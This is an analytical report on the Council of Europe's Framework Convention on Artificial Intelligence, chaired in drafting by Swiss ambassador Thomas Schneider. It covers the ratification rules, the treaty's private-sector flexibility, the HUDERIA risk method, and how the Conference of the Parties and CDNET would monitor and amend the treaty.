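# Thomas Schneider on the Council of Europe AI convention: ratification, entry into force and the Conference of the Parties

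## The convention, Schneider's role and the five-ratification rule

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe drew it up to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and opened it for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024. The treaty has not yet taken effect because it needs five ratifications, and by late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it.

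The Council of Europe, which sponsored the treaty, is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU states belong to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, but it has also written technology treaties that countries outside Europe have joined. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, counted 76 parties to its cybercrime convention. The AI treaty is also meant to reach beyond Europe, and eleven non-member states joined the negotiations: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, chaired the committee that produced the text.

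### What the treaty requires

A state, or the EU, becomes a Party once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force for it. Under Article 1, each Party must "adopt or maintain" measures that keep activities across the whole life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. (The full text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025).) According to the Explanatory Report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, the word "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has, and a measure can be as light as interpretative guidance or an administrative circular. The drafters wanted existing human rights to keep applying where AI is involved, and did not intend to create new ones.

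The later chapters are more concrete and require Parties to provide for transparency and oversight suited to the risk, accountability for harm, equality and privacy. Where an AI system can significantly affect human rights, the people affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and must have an authority to complain to. Article 16 requires a continuing process for identifying and reducing risks, with documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each Party must have at least one independent body that oversees compliance, and must report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all Parties that will follow up on the treaty.

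Some of these duties leave governments discretion. Governments need only "seek to ensure", as the context allows, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A Party must assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it decides whether to impose one. The treaty does not cover national defence. A Party also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The treaty exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

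### The private-sector declaration

Article 3 applies the convention's full rules to public authorities and any company acting on their behalf, such as a contractor providing a public service. For all other private activity, a Party must "address risks and impacts", but it may choose how. It can apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the principles, remedies and risk rules, to private companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, either at signature or on ratification, and may amend the declaration at any time.

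The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, reproduces three such declarations. Norway undertook at signature to apply the chapters to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI systems on the EU market. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not specify them.

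A Party that chooses the second option must still address private-sector risks. No Party can escape this duty by a reservation, since Article 34 permits only one kind, for federal states. But according to the Explanatory Report, administrative and even voluntary measures may be enough, and the drafters only "expect" the approaches of such Parties to develop over time. A government that makes Ukraine's choice therefore keeps most of the say over what the treaty will mean for companies.

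### Schneider's posts and the negotiations

Schneider came to AI from internet governance. He has coordinated Swiss work on the UN World Summit on the Information Society since 2003, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Thomas Schneider*, and in 2017 he became head of international affairs at Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), with the rank of ambassador. He chaired the Council of Europe's committee on media and information society in 2018 and 2019, according to the OECD's *Thomas Schneider*. The Council's new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) then elected him chair, a post he held from April 2022 to September 2024.

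Schneider (2024) describes how the convention was drafted and adopted in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the slides for a talk he gave in Luxembourg on 7 November 2024. The committee first met in Rome on 4 April 2022, and a "zero draft" went out that June. Negotiations on the text began in January 2023. The committee adopted the text on 14 March 2024, a day before its deadline, and the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body, adopted it on 17 May.

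The choice that Article 3 gives governments over private companies also drew the sharpest complaint about Schneider's chairmanship. Swissinfo's *US stooge or neutral Swiss?*, a profile from the end of his term, quotes David Sommer of the Digital Society association, who suspected that flexibility over companies was traded for an American signature. Sommer added that some civil society groups felt Schneider had steered the talks that way. Schneider replied that a chair moderates while the 46 member states decide, and that the EU and other member states had more speaking time than the United States and Canada. Sommer said only that the trade "may have been made" and did not know how free Schneider had been to act, so there is little evidence for the charge against Schneider personally. The pressure for flexibility is better documented. Swissinfo reports that the United States, Canada and the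 United Kingdom all argued against binding obligations for private companies, and the final text has an option that suits that position.

Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain succeeded Schneider as chair in September 2024, and Schneider stayed on as vice-chair. The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025, so the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider speaks on global AI readiness at Mobile World Congress* (2026), a notice dated 2 March, calls him "former Vice-Chair". A new body, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), started work in January 2026 and acts as custodian of the convention until the Conference of the Parties exists, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*. At its first plenary in April, it elected Hernández Ramos chair and Schneider vice-chair, according to the Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting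 in Strasbourg* (2026). In the Swiss administration, Schneider was by then Vice-Director of OFCOM and Co-Director of its international relations, the titles he used in a speech in New Delhi that February (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*).

### From signature to entry into force

Article 30 sets out how the treaty enters into force. The Council of Europe's 46 member states, the eleven non-members that took part in the negotiations, and the EU may sign it. To be bound by its rules, a signatory must also ratify it by depositing a formal instrument with the Secretary General after completing its domestic procedures. Some legal systems call this step "acceptance" or "approval", with the same effect.

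The treaty can enter into force once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have expressed their consent to be bound. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If the fifth qualifying ratification arrives on 10 March 2027, for example, the three months expire on 10 June and the treaty takes effect on 1 July. Any other date in March would lead to the same day, while a ratification on 1 April would delay the start to 1 August. The wait therefore ranges from three months and a day to about four months.

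The condition about member states can delay entry into force even after five ratifications. If the EU, Canada, Japan, Norway and Iceland were the first five to ratify, the three-month period would not start, because only Norway and Iceland are members of the Council of Europe. A sixth ratification from another member, such as Moldova, would start it. Signatories that ratify after that period has started have their own three-month wait. In the March example, a state that ratified on 20 April 2027 would become a Party on 1 August, a month after the treaty entered into force for the first group.

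Schneider's Luxembourg slides summarise the rule as "3 months after ratification of 5 countries", with a note that at least three must be Council of Europe members. Both numbers are right, but the summary omits the wait until the first day of the next month after the three months end. In the example above, a literal reader would expect the treaty to enter into force on 10 June 2027, three weeks early. That hardly matters on a conference slide. The word "countries" can mislead more seriously, because Article 30 counts "signatories" and the EU is one of them.

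### Thirty-six countries, ten signatories

On the same slide Schneider wrote that "36 countries signed on the first day". The Dutch register lists ten signatories for 5 September 2024: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Schneider's figure is the nine states plus the EU's 27 members. Six days before Schneider, Hanne Juncher, a Council of Europe director, had kept the two numbers separate. In *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), she counted nine countries, plus an EU signature "on behalf of its 27 member states".

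France and Germany have not signed the treaty themselves. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 of 21 April 2026* (2026), by which EU governments approved the convention, gives the legal reason. The treaty overlaps heavily with the AI Act, so joining it could affect common EU rules, and EU law gives the Union sole power to conclude such agreements. Under the decision, therefore, "only the Union should become a party".

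Schneider's figure of 36 is a fair measure of how many countries supported the treaty on its first day, but it doesn't show how many ratifications count under Article 30. The EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 did not take the treaty past the five-ratification threshold, as it would have if its 27 member states were counted separately.

Other published counts need the same care. Rotenberg gives 37 signatories for January 2025, which is Schneider's method with Montenegro added. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) puts Montenegro among the first-day signatories, but the register dates its signature to 5 November 2024, and neither Schneider nor Juncher included it. (The "MO" in Schneider's list is Moldova.)

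### Whether the EU counts towards the five

A ratification by the EU counts toward the five. Article 30 lists the EU among those entitled to sign, then requires five "signatories" without specifying that they must be states. The Explanatory Report, which Rotenberg reprints, also refers to five ratifications, acceptances or approvals. Neither document addresses the EU's case explicitly, and the Explanatory Report is, by its own terms, not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is hard to read the wording any other way.

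The EU cannot count towards the three, because these must be "member States of the Council of Europe". The EU is neither a state nor a member, and Article 30 lists it separately from the members. Its 27 member states belong to the Council of Europe, but they do not count either, because they have not consented to the treaty in their own names. As long as the EU maintains that only the Union should join, the three must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification in May, so the treaty needs four more, including at least three from those 19 members.

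EU governments agreed in April 2026 that the Commission should propose letting member states join the convention alongside the Union if the Union fails to obtain 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. That would come too late to help reach the five ratifications needed for entry into force, because the Conference adopts its rules of procedure only after the treaty is in force.

### How other states could join

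A state outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the negotiations cannot sign the treaty and can join only by accession under Article 31, once the treaty is in force. The Committee of Ministers must consult the existing Parties and obtain their unanimous consent before voting on an invitation. The invitation needs a two-thirds majority under the organisation's statute and the unanimous support of the Parties that have seats on the Committee. If the invited state deposits an instrument of accession, the treaty binds it from the first day of the month after the usual three-month period ends.

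Juncher ended her November 2024 speech by encouraging like-minded states everywhere "to accede". Strictly speaking, no state could accede then or has been able to since, because accession is possible only after the convention enters into force. Egypt, which CDNET recently admitted as an observer according to the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum* (2026), would then also need an invitation, which any single Party could block. Canada and Japan had taken part in the negotiations, so they could sign instead, and did so in February 2025.

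## Schneider's case for a general treaty that later rules make specific

Schneider sees the convention's general wording as a strength. He argues that a treaty on AI has to last for years and attract countries outside Europe, and that a detailed text would do neither. He therefore wants the convention to establish what governments must protect, leave them room to decide how, and allow more specific rules to follow. His argument has changed little since 2024.

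At the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, Schneider said on 15 December 2024 that the convention is "supposed to hold for a few years", "10, hopefully 20", and so "needs to be on a very general level". The transcript in Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024) attributes the whole passage to Schneider, but it opens with Mauricio Gibson, a British official, discussing the treaty's exemption for research. Schneider's words begin at "just to add to this". In his Luxembourg slides, Schneider likewise called the treaty "future-proof" because it operates at a high level and does not regulate technology. For example, a rule written for one kind of model could be out of date within a few years, but a duty to give people enough information to contest a decision applies whatever kind of system made it.

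Schneider explained why the treaty needed non-European members in June 2024 at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. According to the transcript in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), negotiators had fought over whether to build the treaty on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court in Strasbourg or to write something that other countries could join. Schneider wanted the wider treaty because most AI systems are developed outside the EU, or even outside Europe. In "Regulating AI and digital technologies", his essay in the Chatham House collection by Krasodomski et al. (2024), he wrote that Europeans had to realise they could not simply transfer the Strasbourg system to a global instrument, and that a more flexible text would attract more countries. A stricter treaty that only Europeans joined would mostly have bound governments that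 already answer to the Strasbourg court.

At the end of the EuroDIG session he described the result as obligations "in the what, with quite an option in the how", and added that "the what is clear". Some obligations are less clear than others. When Lina Viltrakienė, Lithuania's ambassador for the digital economy, asked in December 2024 how the treaty would help against AI-driven disinformation, Schneider pointed to one very general duty to secure the functioning of democratic processes. He said the text goes little further because countries organise those processes differently. The duty leaves open whether governments must act against false information.

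Schneider expects other instruments to supply such detail. In December 2024 he said that the convention would need to be "complemented by other more specific soft and hard law", meaning both non-binding guidance and binding rules. He gave the Council of Europe's work on generative AI and freedom of expression as an example. He repeated the point in a keynote in Delhi on 20 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). He said there would have to be "many more binding and non-binding norms", including rules for particular sectors, and that he hoped the treaty would enter into force "very soon".

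Other negotiators have given more practical reasons for the general wording. Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, said at EuroDIG that some governments had wanted more, such as a specific bill of rights for AI. He said they gave this up because countries without national AI laws did not want a detailed international one first, and only very general principles would keep those countries on board. Jasper Finke, head of the German delegation, emphasized the limited time when he spoke in a personal capacity in May 2025. *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Digital Watch, 2025) reports that he put the negotiations at about a year and a half and asked listeners to judge the content with that in mind. Durability was at most one reason for the general wording, even if that wording does help the treaty last, and some of the states that accepted it would have preferred a tighter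 text.

### The engine analogy

Schneider likes to compare AI to the combustion engine. In the Chatham House essay, he wrote that no single "engine law" governs every engine. Governments mostly regulate the machines that engines power and the risks of using them, with separate rules for drivers, fuel and roads. *AI Governance Day*, a report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes him as saying that what matters is "the function of the engine, the effect of the tool". In Delhi, he said that 200 years of engines have produced thousands of technical, legal and unwritten social norms, which governments are still adapting.

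Some of these norms are more uniform across countries than others. Aviation rules are much the same everywhere, but countries differ on which side of the road to drive. Schneider expects a similar mixture for AI, in which national rules need not be identical but should be "interoperable", or able to work together. A hospital's diagnostic software and a court's case-sorting software might then face different rules even if both ran on the same model.

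If the convention is one norm among thousands, as in the analogy, a new kind of AI system is usually a reason to add another norm and only rarely a reason to amend the treaty. In the essay, Schneider wrote that the supplementary norms would need continuous adaptation in each country, and he suggested regulatory "updates" or "releases" like those for software. He said less about changing the treaty itself. When Nigel Cassimire of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union asked in December 2024 whether it might be adjusted as more countries joined, Schneider explained how they could join and cooperate. David Fairchild, who had led Canada's delegation, addressed the question of adjustment by pointing to the future Conference of the Parties.

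Schneider concedes that his comparison of AI with engines is "far from perfect". AI systems can be copied at will, cross borders almost instantly and change as they learn, and even their creators sometimes do not understand them. He concludes that the rules must be as agile as the technology. These differences also weaken his case for national leeway. Countries can have different traffic rules because a car is normally on one country's roads at a time. Software used in a hundred countries on the day of its release is more like an aircraft, and Schneider himself cites aviation as an area with highly uniform rules. Engine regulation shows that a patchwork of norms can work, but it took two centuries to develop, and Schneider wants AI governance to move in "smaller and faster steps".

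### HUDERIA, the method for putting the duties into practice

Wade Hoxtell writes in a Global Public Policy Institute policy brief that the treaty's promise depends partly on attracting broad support and putting its principles into practice. General wording makes it easier to attract support but makes the principles harder to apply. The Council of Europe addresses this difficulty mainly through HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

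In December 2024, Schneider described guidance on three levels. The convention contains the basic requirements, such as the duty in Article 16 to identify and reduce risks. The HUDERIA Methodology, a document of about 20 pages, explains how to carry out an assessment. The CAI adopted it on 28 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*. The HUDERIA Model, which the committee was to work on in 2025, is the most detailed level and contains questionnaires. Schneider said the committee would work on it with the IEEE, an association of engineers, and the international standards bodies IEC and ISO. He said programmers are probably more familiar with technical standards than with treaties, and he wanted a bridge between the two.

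Jordi Ascensi Sala, who headed Andorra's delegation, explained the method at the session where Finke spoke. Users look at the settings in which a system was developed and will operate, and consult the people it affects. They judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, probability and reversibility, and repeat the exercise over the system's life. For instance, a benefits agency that planned to automate its fraud checks would ask how many claimants false alarms could affect, how likely false alarms were, and whether it could make up for a wrongly stopped payment. Fairchild told EuroDIG that Canada had brought a case study from its immigration department, which uses many AI systems.

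The detailed level is still incomplete. The Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports that the CAI adopted the first part of the Model at its last plenary, in November 2025. This part is a set of structured questions called the COBRA (Context-Based Risk Analysis) resources. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), a news item of 25 February, reports that the Committee of Ministers "approved" the resources, but the formal decision from that meeting uses weaker language, recording that the ministers' deputies "took note" of them. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* describes a later meeting at which an online tool, a study of what private companies need and further parts of the Model were still under discussion.

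HUDERIA should be most useful to governments and small organisations that want to comply but lack a method. Ascensi Sala had small companies and municipalities in mind, and spoke of training, visual guides and a shared library of knowledge. Allison Peters, a US State Department official, said in December 2024 that her country already had its own risk framework, from the standards agency NIST, and wanted HUDERIA to be compatible with such systems. Parties are not obliged to use HUDERIA, so it makes compliance easier without limiting how they comply. A government that wants to do as little as possible can choose another method.

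### How far the cybercrime treaty is a precedent

Schneider cites the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as evidence that a Council of Europe treaty can spread across the world. In December 2024 he said that it had "around 70" parties, though he did not know the exact number, and that "way more than a hundred countries" were in contact with the Council of Europe about it. His figure for the parties was a little low. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 Parties as of 2 June 2026, and its accession dates imply that 77 countries had joined by the day he spoke.

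His larger figure depends on what counts as contact. According to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, 97 states were members or observers of the treaty's committee at the end of 2025, while 186 had taken part in Council of Europe activities on cybercrime.

This growth took a long time. The Council of Europe's *Milestones*, a timeline of the treaty, shows that it opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force 31 months later, in July 2004. Thirty countries had joined by the end of 2010, and only the United States was from outside the Council of Europe. Membership reached 47 by the end of 2015 and 66 by the end of 2021, and most of the countries that joined after 2015 were not Council of Europe members.

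To enter into force as quickly, the AI convention would need its remaining ratifications by the end of December 2026. If it then gained Parties at the same rate, it would have about 66 in 2044, at the far end of the 10 to 20 years that Schneider hopes it will last.

The Budapest Convention also offers a test of his claim that specific rules can follow a general text, and soft law has worked better there than binding additions. Since 2013 the treaty's committee has issued guidance notes that apply the 2001 wording to botnets, phishing, election interference and, in 2022, ransomware. A binding protocol on racist and xenophobic acts, open since January 2003, has 38 Parties, fewer than half as many as the main treaty. Another, on electronic evidence, opened in May 2022 and had 52 signatures by June 2026, but only four states had ratified it. If the AI convention follows the same course, guidance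 will come much sooner than new binding rules.

The comparison with the Budapest Convention fails because countries gain different things by joining the two treaties. Budapest gives its Parties a legal framework for helping one another with investigations. It also lets hundreds of practitioners build contacts for use in specific cases, including emergencies, according to the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*. A police force that needs evidence from another country has a practical reason to want both countries in the treaty. The AI convention mostly governs how each state protects people at home, and Peters expected cooperation under it to consist largely of sharing good practice.

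The Budapest Convention is also more specific. It names acts that Parties must make crimes, so outsiders can compare it with a country's criminal code, and countries that never join can use it as a model law. A treaty that leaves the "how" open gives legislators less to copy and makes compliance harder to check.

### Benedek's objection

At EuroDIG on 19 June 2024, a month after the treaty's adoption, Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz congratulated the negotiators and noted that their text, unlike UNESCO's ethical guidance on AI, would be binding. But he said states seemed free to comply either through binding laws or by letting companies regulate themselves. If so, he asked, "what is the value added of a binding convention?"

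Fairchild answered that a "half loaf is better than no loaf". He said that getting a treaty is sometimes more important than getting the language right, and that later protocols could improve this one. Hernández Ramos saw no problem within the EU, where the AI Act already binds companies. For countries outside the EU, he thought it was better to have a general agreement and trust that they wanted to regulate than to have nothing.

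Both men defended the treaty as better than no treaty, which Benedek had not disputed. Fairchild had come closer to answering Benedek earlier in the session, when he said that signing a treaty creates legal obligations and that nothing else under international discussion, at the UN or elsewhere, was binding. This is a real difference, but a modest one for companies, since voluntary measures may be enough to comply.

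Schneider, who was moderating, mentioned Benedek's criticism near the end but shifted the subject to democracy. He asked whether people really wanted a treaty that obliged states to regulate the media and decide what is true, and said that would be impossible in Switzerland. This is a good reason to keep binding rules on disinformation general, but it does not explain why rules for companies should be equally general. Schneider had himself given an argument for stricter company rules a few minutes earlier when, speaking as an economist, he said that competition gives people an incentive to "go to the limits" of what human rights allow.

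He was also more cautious than Hernández Ramos about the EU, where governments were finding the AI Act and other digital laws "a little bit of a struggle" to implement. He said that the convention and the AI Act now existed on paper, and that making them work would be "at least as complex as developing the papers". In his Chatham House essay, he wrote that the convention had taken 19 months of intense negotiation. The convention is not yet in force more than 30 months after its adoption.

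## How the Conference of the Parties would monitor and change the treaty

Once the convention is in force, the Conference of the Parties can review what governments do, make recommendations and propose changes to the treaty, but it cannot compel a Party to do anything. The rules are in Articles 23 to 29, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce. These articles are short and leave many details to the first governments that join.

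### Who sits in the Conference and what it can do

Each Party sends representatives to the Conference. A government that has signed but not ratified the treaty can attend only if the Conference admits it as an observer. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes the Conference "whenever necessary", and must do so if asked by the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties (three, if there are five Parties).

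The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. If the treaty took effect on 1 July 2027, as in the earlier example, the Parties would have until the middle of 2028. Article 23 provides no fallback if they miss the deadline. It also sets no voting rules. The EU's governments want 27 votes in the Conference, but any other founding Party could block this because the rules of procedure need consensus.

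The Parties are to consult on how well the treaty works, including the effects of their private-sector declarations. They can also make "specific recommendations" on how to interpret and apply it. Suppose a Party declared that voluntary codes would cover its companies, and the codes had little effect. The Conference could discuss the problem and recommend legislation, but the Party could decline. Article 29 leaves governments in a dispute to negotiate or use another peaceful means "of their choice", so another Party could not use the treaty to take that Party to court without its agreement.

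Companies and campaign groups have a weaker position. The Parties should facilitate cooperation with "relevant stakeholders", including through public hearings "where appropriate", and the Conference may suggest to the Committee of Ministers how to involve experts. Neither provision guarantees an outside organisation a seat.

The Council of Europe's secretariat will support the Conference, and Parties that are not members of the organisation must help pay for it. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, notes that Russia's expulsion worsened the Council of Europe's existing budget constraints, which raise doubts about its long-term capacity to manage the treaty.

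### Reports and national oversight bodies

Under Article 24, each Party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and "periodically thereafter", on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and how it addresses risks from private companies. If the treaty took effect in July 2027, the first reports would be due by July 2029, nearly five years after the treaty opened for signature.

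The Conference decides the format of the reports. It could accept a short list of existing laws or ask for evidence of how those laws have worked in particular cases. The treaty does not require governments to publish their reports, and it creates no panel of independent experts to check them. The founding Parties could agree to do more, but they would all have to consent to include this in the first rules of procedure.

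The treaty leaves routine checking to national bodies. Article 26 requires each Party to create or designate at least one, and to give it independence and "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". A government could choose its data protection authority or divide the work among several regulators. These bodies oversee the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", which probably means as implemented in national law and policy. In a country that relied on voluntary codes for companies, the oversight body might have little more than the codes to enforce. Hoxtell warns that smaller states may lack the resources to build effective bodies, while larger ones may choose to do the minimum.

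### Amendments and protocols

Article 28 makes the treaty hard to amend. Suppose Canada had become a Party and wanted to add protection for whistle-blowers:

1. Canada would propose the amendment, and the Secretary General would send it to all the Parties. The Committee of Ministers and the Conference can also propose amendments.
2. The Conference would give the Committee of Ministers its opinion of the proposal.
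3. The Committee of Ministers would consider the proposal and the opinion, and could approve the amendment or let it drop.
4. If the Committee approved it, the text would go to every Party for acceptance.
5. The amendment would take effect on the thirtieth day after all the Parties had notified their acceptance.

At the third step, members of the Council of Europe could vote even if they had never joined the treaty, but Canada could not because it is not a member. At the final step every Party has a veto, which a government can use by never completing its domestic procedures. Amendment therefore becomes harder as more Parties join. If the treaty had as many Parties as the Budapest Convention, an amendment would need 82 acceptances.

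A protocol avoids this problem because it is a separate treaty that adds to the main one and normally binds only the states that ratify it. Some Parties could accept strict rules on AI in elections, for instance, while others stayed out. The convention has no article on protocols, but its preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and Article 23 lists "supplementation" separately from amendment. Protocols fit Schneider's preference for complementary rules, but the process can still be slow, as it was with the Budapest Convention's protocols.

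The Conference can propose an amendment, but only the Committee of Ministers can approve one. For protocols, the treaty provides only that the Parties will consider how to supplement it. Hoxtell therefore overstates the Conference's powers when she writes that it could potentially adopt protocols or amendments.

### Fairchild's "annual process"

David Fairchild of Canada gave the most detailed description of the Conference in the December 2024 session, in answer to Nigel Cassimire's question about adjusting the treaty. He called it "an annual process" and "a multi-stakeholder forum" (Digital Watch's transcript labels him "AUDIENCE"). He said that technical experts, civil society and companies would take part and help keep the treaty under review. He explained that the negotiators had created it because they knew how hard it is to write future-proof international law.

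The treaty requires Parties only to "consult periodically" and does not use the word "annual". The same phrase appears in the text that negotiators finished in March 2024, reproduced in the Council of Europe Committee of Ministers' *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), so "annual" was not removed in the last weeks before adoption. Fairchild may have been describing what he expected to happen. The Parties could require yearly meetings in their rules of procedure.

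The term "multi-stakeholder" also overstates what Article 23 guarantees. Outside groups can contribute, but only governments and the EU will be members. The negotiations give some reason for caution about the role of outside groups. Hoxtell reports that 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry could attend the plenary sessions, but that governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

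Schneider, who was chairing the session, invited other countries to take part in "the wider process on cooperation and exchange of best practice". Earlier he had said that what mattered was "not just the convention and the parties" but also the cooperation around them. He did not mention the Conference during the session, so his remarks there do not show how often he thinks it should meet, how closely it should examine governments' reports, or whether it should initiate the more specific rules he expects.

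### The demand for independent monitoring

Hoxtell reports that participants in a 2021 consultation, held before the treaty text was written, had differing views on how strong any monitoring and enforcement should be. More than 200 people took part. During the negotiations, the civil society organisations Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law called for independent oversight and explicit bans on unacceptable uses of AI. They warned that without enforceable rights the treaty could become a declaration of principles with little binding force.

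The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, took a position between the campaigners and the negotiators. It adopted its opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), on 18 April, a month before the treaty was adopted. The Assembly accepted that a text for countries with different legal systems had to be general. But it called the separate treatment of private companies "a significant loophole" and wanted the Conference to "conduct a proper review" of how every Party dealt with the issue. It believed that reporting and "peer pressure" would then bring progress over time, even among non-European Parties that chose not to apply the full rules to companies.

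The Assembly also proposed changes to the text. One would have given national oversight bodies the power to investigate and to act on complaints. Another would have invited national parliaments to take part in the follow-up and the Assembly to regularly review implementation. The final treaty contains neither. The Assembly also asked to participate in the Conference. The treaty does not provide for this, but the rules of procedure could allow it.

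Of these ideas, investigative powers would probably have made the most difference. Peer pressure depends on what governments disclose, and they are unlikely to report failures they have not noticed or would prefer to hide. A national body that can demand documents might find those failures. Article 26 requires "necessary" powers but leaves governments to judge what is necessary, so some may grant investigative powers anyway. Under Article 14, people affected by an AI system must be able to complain to "competent authorities", though these need not be the bodies that oversee the treaty.

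Courts could also give the treaty some force. Hoxtell suggests that national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, could draw on the treaty's principles when they apply existing rights. That would help people in Council of Europe countries more than people in Canada or Japan, which are outside the European Court's jurisdiction.

The negotiators again argue that a stricter treaty would have attracted fewer countries. Fairchild conceded in December 2024 that they could have had a stronger instrument, or a weaker one, but said they had struck "a fine balance". (The transcript attributes this remark to Schneider, but the speaker refers to "Canada's perspective".) This argument is more persuasive for the treaty's duties than for its monitoring, because rules on transparency or private companies might have forced some governments to change their laws, while publishing a report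 every few years would not.

### Early ratifiers and the cost of disclosure

Hoxtell argues that the first governments to ratify will largely decide how useful the Conference becomes. They will write its rules of procedure, and their reports will set a precedent for how much Parties disclose. He thinks detailed disclosure could be one of the treaty's most tangible benefits because it would help civil society scrutinise governments. But he warns that a high standard could deter governments that have not yet joined. The EU could therefore press for transparency and strict reporting, or accept looser rules in the hope of attracting more Parties.

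The first part of the argument follows from the treaty text, but the consensus rule limits what an ambitious government can achieve. If four of the first five Parties wanted to publish all reports, they could not outvote a fifth that refused. The most reluctant founding Party may therefore have more influence over the rules than the EU.

Hoxtell expected EU member states to be the largest group of early ratifiers. That now looks unlikely, because only the EU itself is joining, as one of at least five Parties.

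His warning that disclosure could deter governments is plausible, but he gives no example of a government that has hesitated because of it. He supports the claim that early ratifiers will set precedents by citing an interview with an unnamed government participant in the negotiations. Signatories may have been slow to ratify because they worry about future disclosure rules, but the Conference has none yet. Article 24 already requires every Party to report, so stricter rules would only determine how much detail governments must give and who can read it.

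Detailed questions and published answers also deter different governments. A long questionnaire burdens a small administration with few AI specialists, even if it has nothing to hide. Publishing the answers takes almost no work, but a government that expects criticism won't welcome it. The Conference could use a short standard form and publish every answer, an option that Hoxtell's choice between strict and loose reporting leaves out. Outsiders could then compare Parties without much extra work for officials.

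A member of the bureau that steered the CAI's work, however, told Hoxtell that if some key states ratify, others may follow because they want a say in how the Conference is designed. This incentive to ratify should be strongest before the Conference adopts its rules, but it has had little visible effect so far.

Governments can also avoid scrutiny after they join. A Party may change its private-sector declaration at any time, and Article 35 lets it leave the treaty with three to four months' notice. If the Conference demanded too much too early, it could lose existing Parties and deter potential ones.

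### CDNET, the custodian until the Conference exists

Until the treaty enters into force, CDNET, the committee that succeeded the CAI, is responsible for following it. The ministers' deputies decided to establish CDNET on 18 November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) on the CAI's last plenary. Its mandate, set out in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), runs until 31 December 2027. As custodian, CDNET must "follow and promote" signatures and ratifications. It also continues the work on HUDERIA and can propose common policies, including new standards.

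By the end of June 2027, CDNET is to complete a study of trends in AI use that raise specific issues for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A strategy report is due six months later. The study could later be useful to the Conference because it might identify subjects for a protocol, and CDNET could suggest one to the Committee of Ministers.

CDNET cannot do the Conference's job in the meantime. It cannot require reports under Article 24, adopt the Conference's rules or propose amendments under Article 28. Its voting membership is also different. All 46 Council of Europe states can vote, whether or not they have signed the treaty, while the EU attends without a vote even though it was the first to ratify.

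CDNET could still draft rules of procedure and a model report, which the Parties would be free to change. This would help because the Parties will have only twelve months to reach consensus. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) lists no such item on the agenda of CDNET's first meeting, in April 2026. Members discussed progress on signatures and ratifications, and heard that the interim effort to promote the treaty had produced nearly a hundred activities. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists further plenaries planned for October 2026 and April 2027.

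The April meeting also gave an early indication of how the Conference might treat outside groups. CDNET admitted 34 organisations as observers, among them AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch, the International Chamber of Commerce and the IEEE. But Türkiye objected to the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The committee unanimously accepted the objection, then reopened the question the next day at the Netherlands' request. Members could not agree whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, and postponed the decision until June. If the Conference also required unanimity to admit observers, one government could keep out a group that the others wanted to admit.

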